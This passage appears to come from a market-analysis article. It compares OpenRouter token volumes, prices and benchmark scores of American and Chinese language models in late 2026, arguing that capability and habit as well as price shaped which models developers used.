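The July 30 price cut brought OpenAI a lot of traffic. Temporary discounts on OpenRouter can't explain all of it, because they ended on August 14. In the seven days to September 15, GPT-5.6 Luna was the most-used model on OpenRouter, processing 17.4 trillion tokens, about four fifths of the American total. The Chinese lead was smaller that week than in any other week in the table.

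GPT-5.6 Luna was also about as good as its Chinese rivals. In August, Luna and GLM-5.2 both scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek's newest V4 Flash scored 50, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, from DeepLearning.AI. Luna still cost substantially more per task than V4 Flash. So an American model could take first place without being the cheapest, as long as it was cheap and about as good. A few very large customers may have been largely responsible, as they were just after the discounts.

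GPT-6 Luna cost half as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, for input and less than half as much for output, but it drew less traffic. In late October it processed 9 trillion tokens a week. GPT-5.6 Luna had by then dropped out of the top ten, so it processed less than 5.2 trillion. Together they processed less than 14.2 trillion, which is below what GPT-5.6 Luna alone processed per week in September, even though OpenRouter's total traffic had grown by almost half. If traffic depended only on price, it should not have fallen.

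### What the small models did for the money

One reason may be that GPT-6 Luna was a weaker model. Willison cites Artificial Analysis' scores and average costs per task for the three American models priced at $0.10 and $0.50. The last row of the table is a rough estimate.

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 9.5 | $0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low reasoning | 19 | $0.04 |
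| GPT-6 Luna, very high reasoning | 23.5 | $0.10 |
| Muse Ember, very high reasoning | 34 | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, very high reasoning | 34.5 | $0.25 |
| Muse Ember, highest reasoning | 36 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, estimate | 37 or more | $0.04 to $0.08 |

These scores aren't comparable with August's, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Kimi K3 scored 57 in August and 43.8 in mid-September. GPT-5.6 Luna was 6 points behind Kimi K3 in August, and GPT-6 Luna was 20 points behind its September score. Harder tests could widen the gap, but probably not by that much, so OpenAI seems to have offered a cheaper, less capable model.

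The estimate for V4.1 Flash starts from the July 31 version of V4 Flash, which was 7 points behind Kimi K3 and cost 3 cents per task. Seven points below Kimi K3's 43.8 is about 37, and V4.1 Flash should do at least as well as the model it replaced. At its prices, an agent step costs about a third more than it did with V4 Flash in May, so a task would cost 4 cents off-peak and 8 cents at peak if it used as many tokens. The new tests may take more tokens than the old ones, so the cost could be higher.

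If the estimate is roughly right, Haiku cost 3 to 6 times as much as V4.1 Flash for work of similar quality, and Muse Ember cost 2 to 3.5 times as much. Luna cost more and did much less. Even at equal prices per token, developers would therefore have noticed a difference in their bills or results.

That doesn't explain everything, because Muse Ember came close to DeepSeek on both counts and still wasn't among the nine most-used models in the week to November 29. By then it had been on sale for less than three weeks. The October version of V4.1 Flash reached first place in only one week, but DeepSeek already had customers to draw on.

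### Did price stop mattering?

Price seems to have become less important. V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the week to October 11. Seven weeks later, its two versions processed 113.5 trillion. DeepSeek hadn't lowered the price when it released the new version on October 17, but it said the new model was better at software development and automation.

Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, went further and told Chu that DeepSeek's lead was remarkable because the company had significantly raised its prices in August. But V4.1 Flash led the ranking, and DeepSeek had cut its prices when it released that model in September. V4 Pro, whose output price had more than doubled, wasn't in the top ten in mid-September or late October.

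Price also still determined which models could get large volumes. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, collected OpenRouter's daily figures from early August. About 80 percent of the tokens went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 percent went to models at $5 or more. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, but it was still far from cheap. It processed 0.8 trillion tokens in its first days, compared with 35 trillion that week for the newest V4.1 Flash. New models need more than a few days to gain users, though, and Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights.

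Customers who wanted the best model were willing to pay more for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models on Vercel. These customers were very unlikely to be choosing between Astra and a model priced at $0.15.

### Habit and free models

Developers may also stay with a model because they have already tested it and written their prompts for it. DeepSeek's users show signs of this. In late October, the April version of V4 Flash still had more requests in the 10,000-token class than any newer DeepSeek model, although *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows three later Flash releases before that date. On its own service, DeepSeek kept the old model names working and put V4.1 Flash behind them, so its direct customers stayed with DeepSeek without having to change anything.

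Habit is a less convincing explanation for the platform as a whole. Walker reported that the model developer with the most tokens had changed five times in eight quarters. At the start of the year, Anthropic received about 80 percent of what customers spent on Anthropic and OpenAI together, but by September the split was nearly even. Customers could have moved from DeepSeek to Luna just as easily, and some apparently did in August and September.

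Free models mattered less than in spring. In the week to October 25, a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens, 15 percent of the Chinese total. Nvidia's free Nemotron made up about a quarter of the American total, so leaving out free models would have widened the Chinese lead slightly. A few days later, MiniMax's free version had fallen out of the daily top ten. The paid version processed 0.68 trillion tokens in a day, while the free version had averaged 1.8 trillion a day.

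By late November, the Chinese lead depended on DeepSeek, whose models weren't free. In the week to November 29, V4.1 Flash alone had eight times the American total, so paid Chinese models led even if every other Chinese model in the top nine was free.
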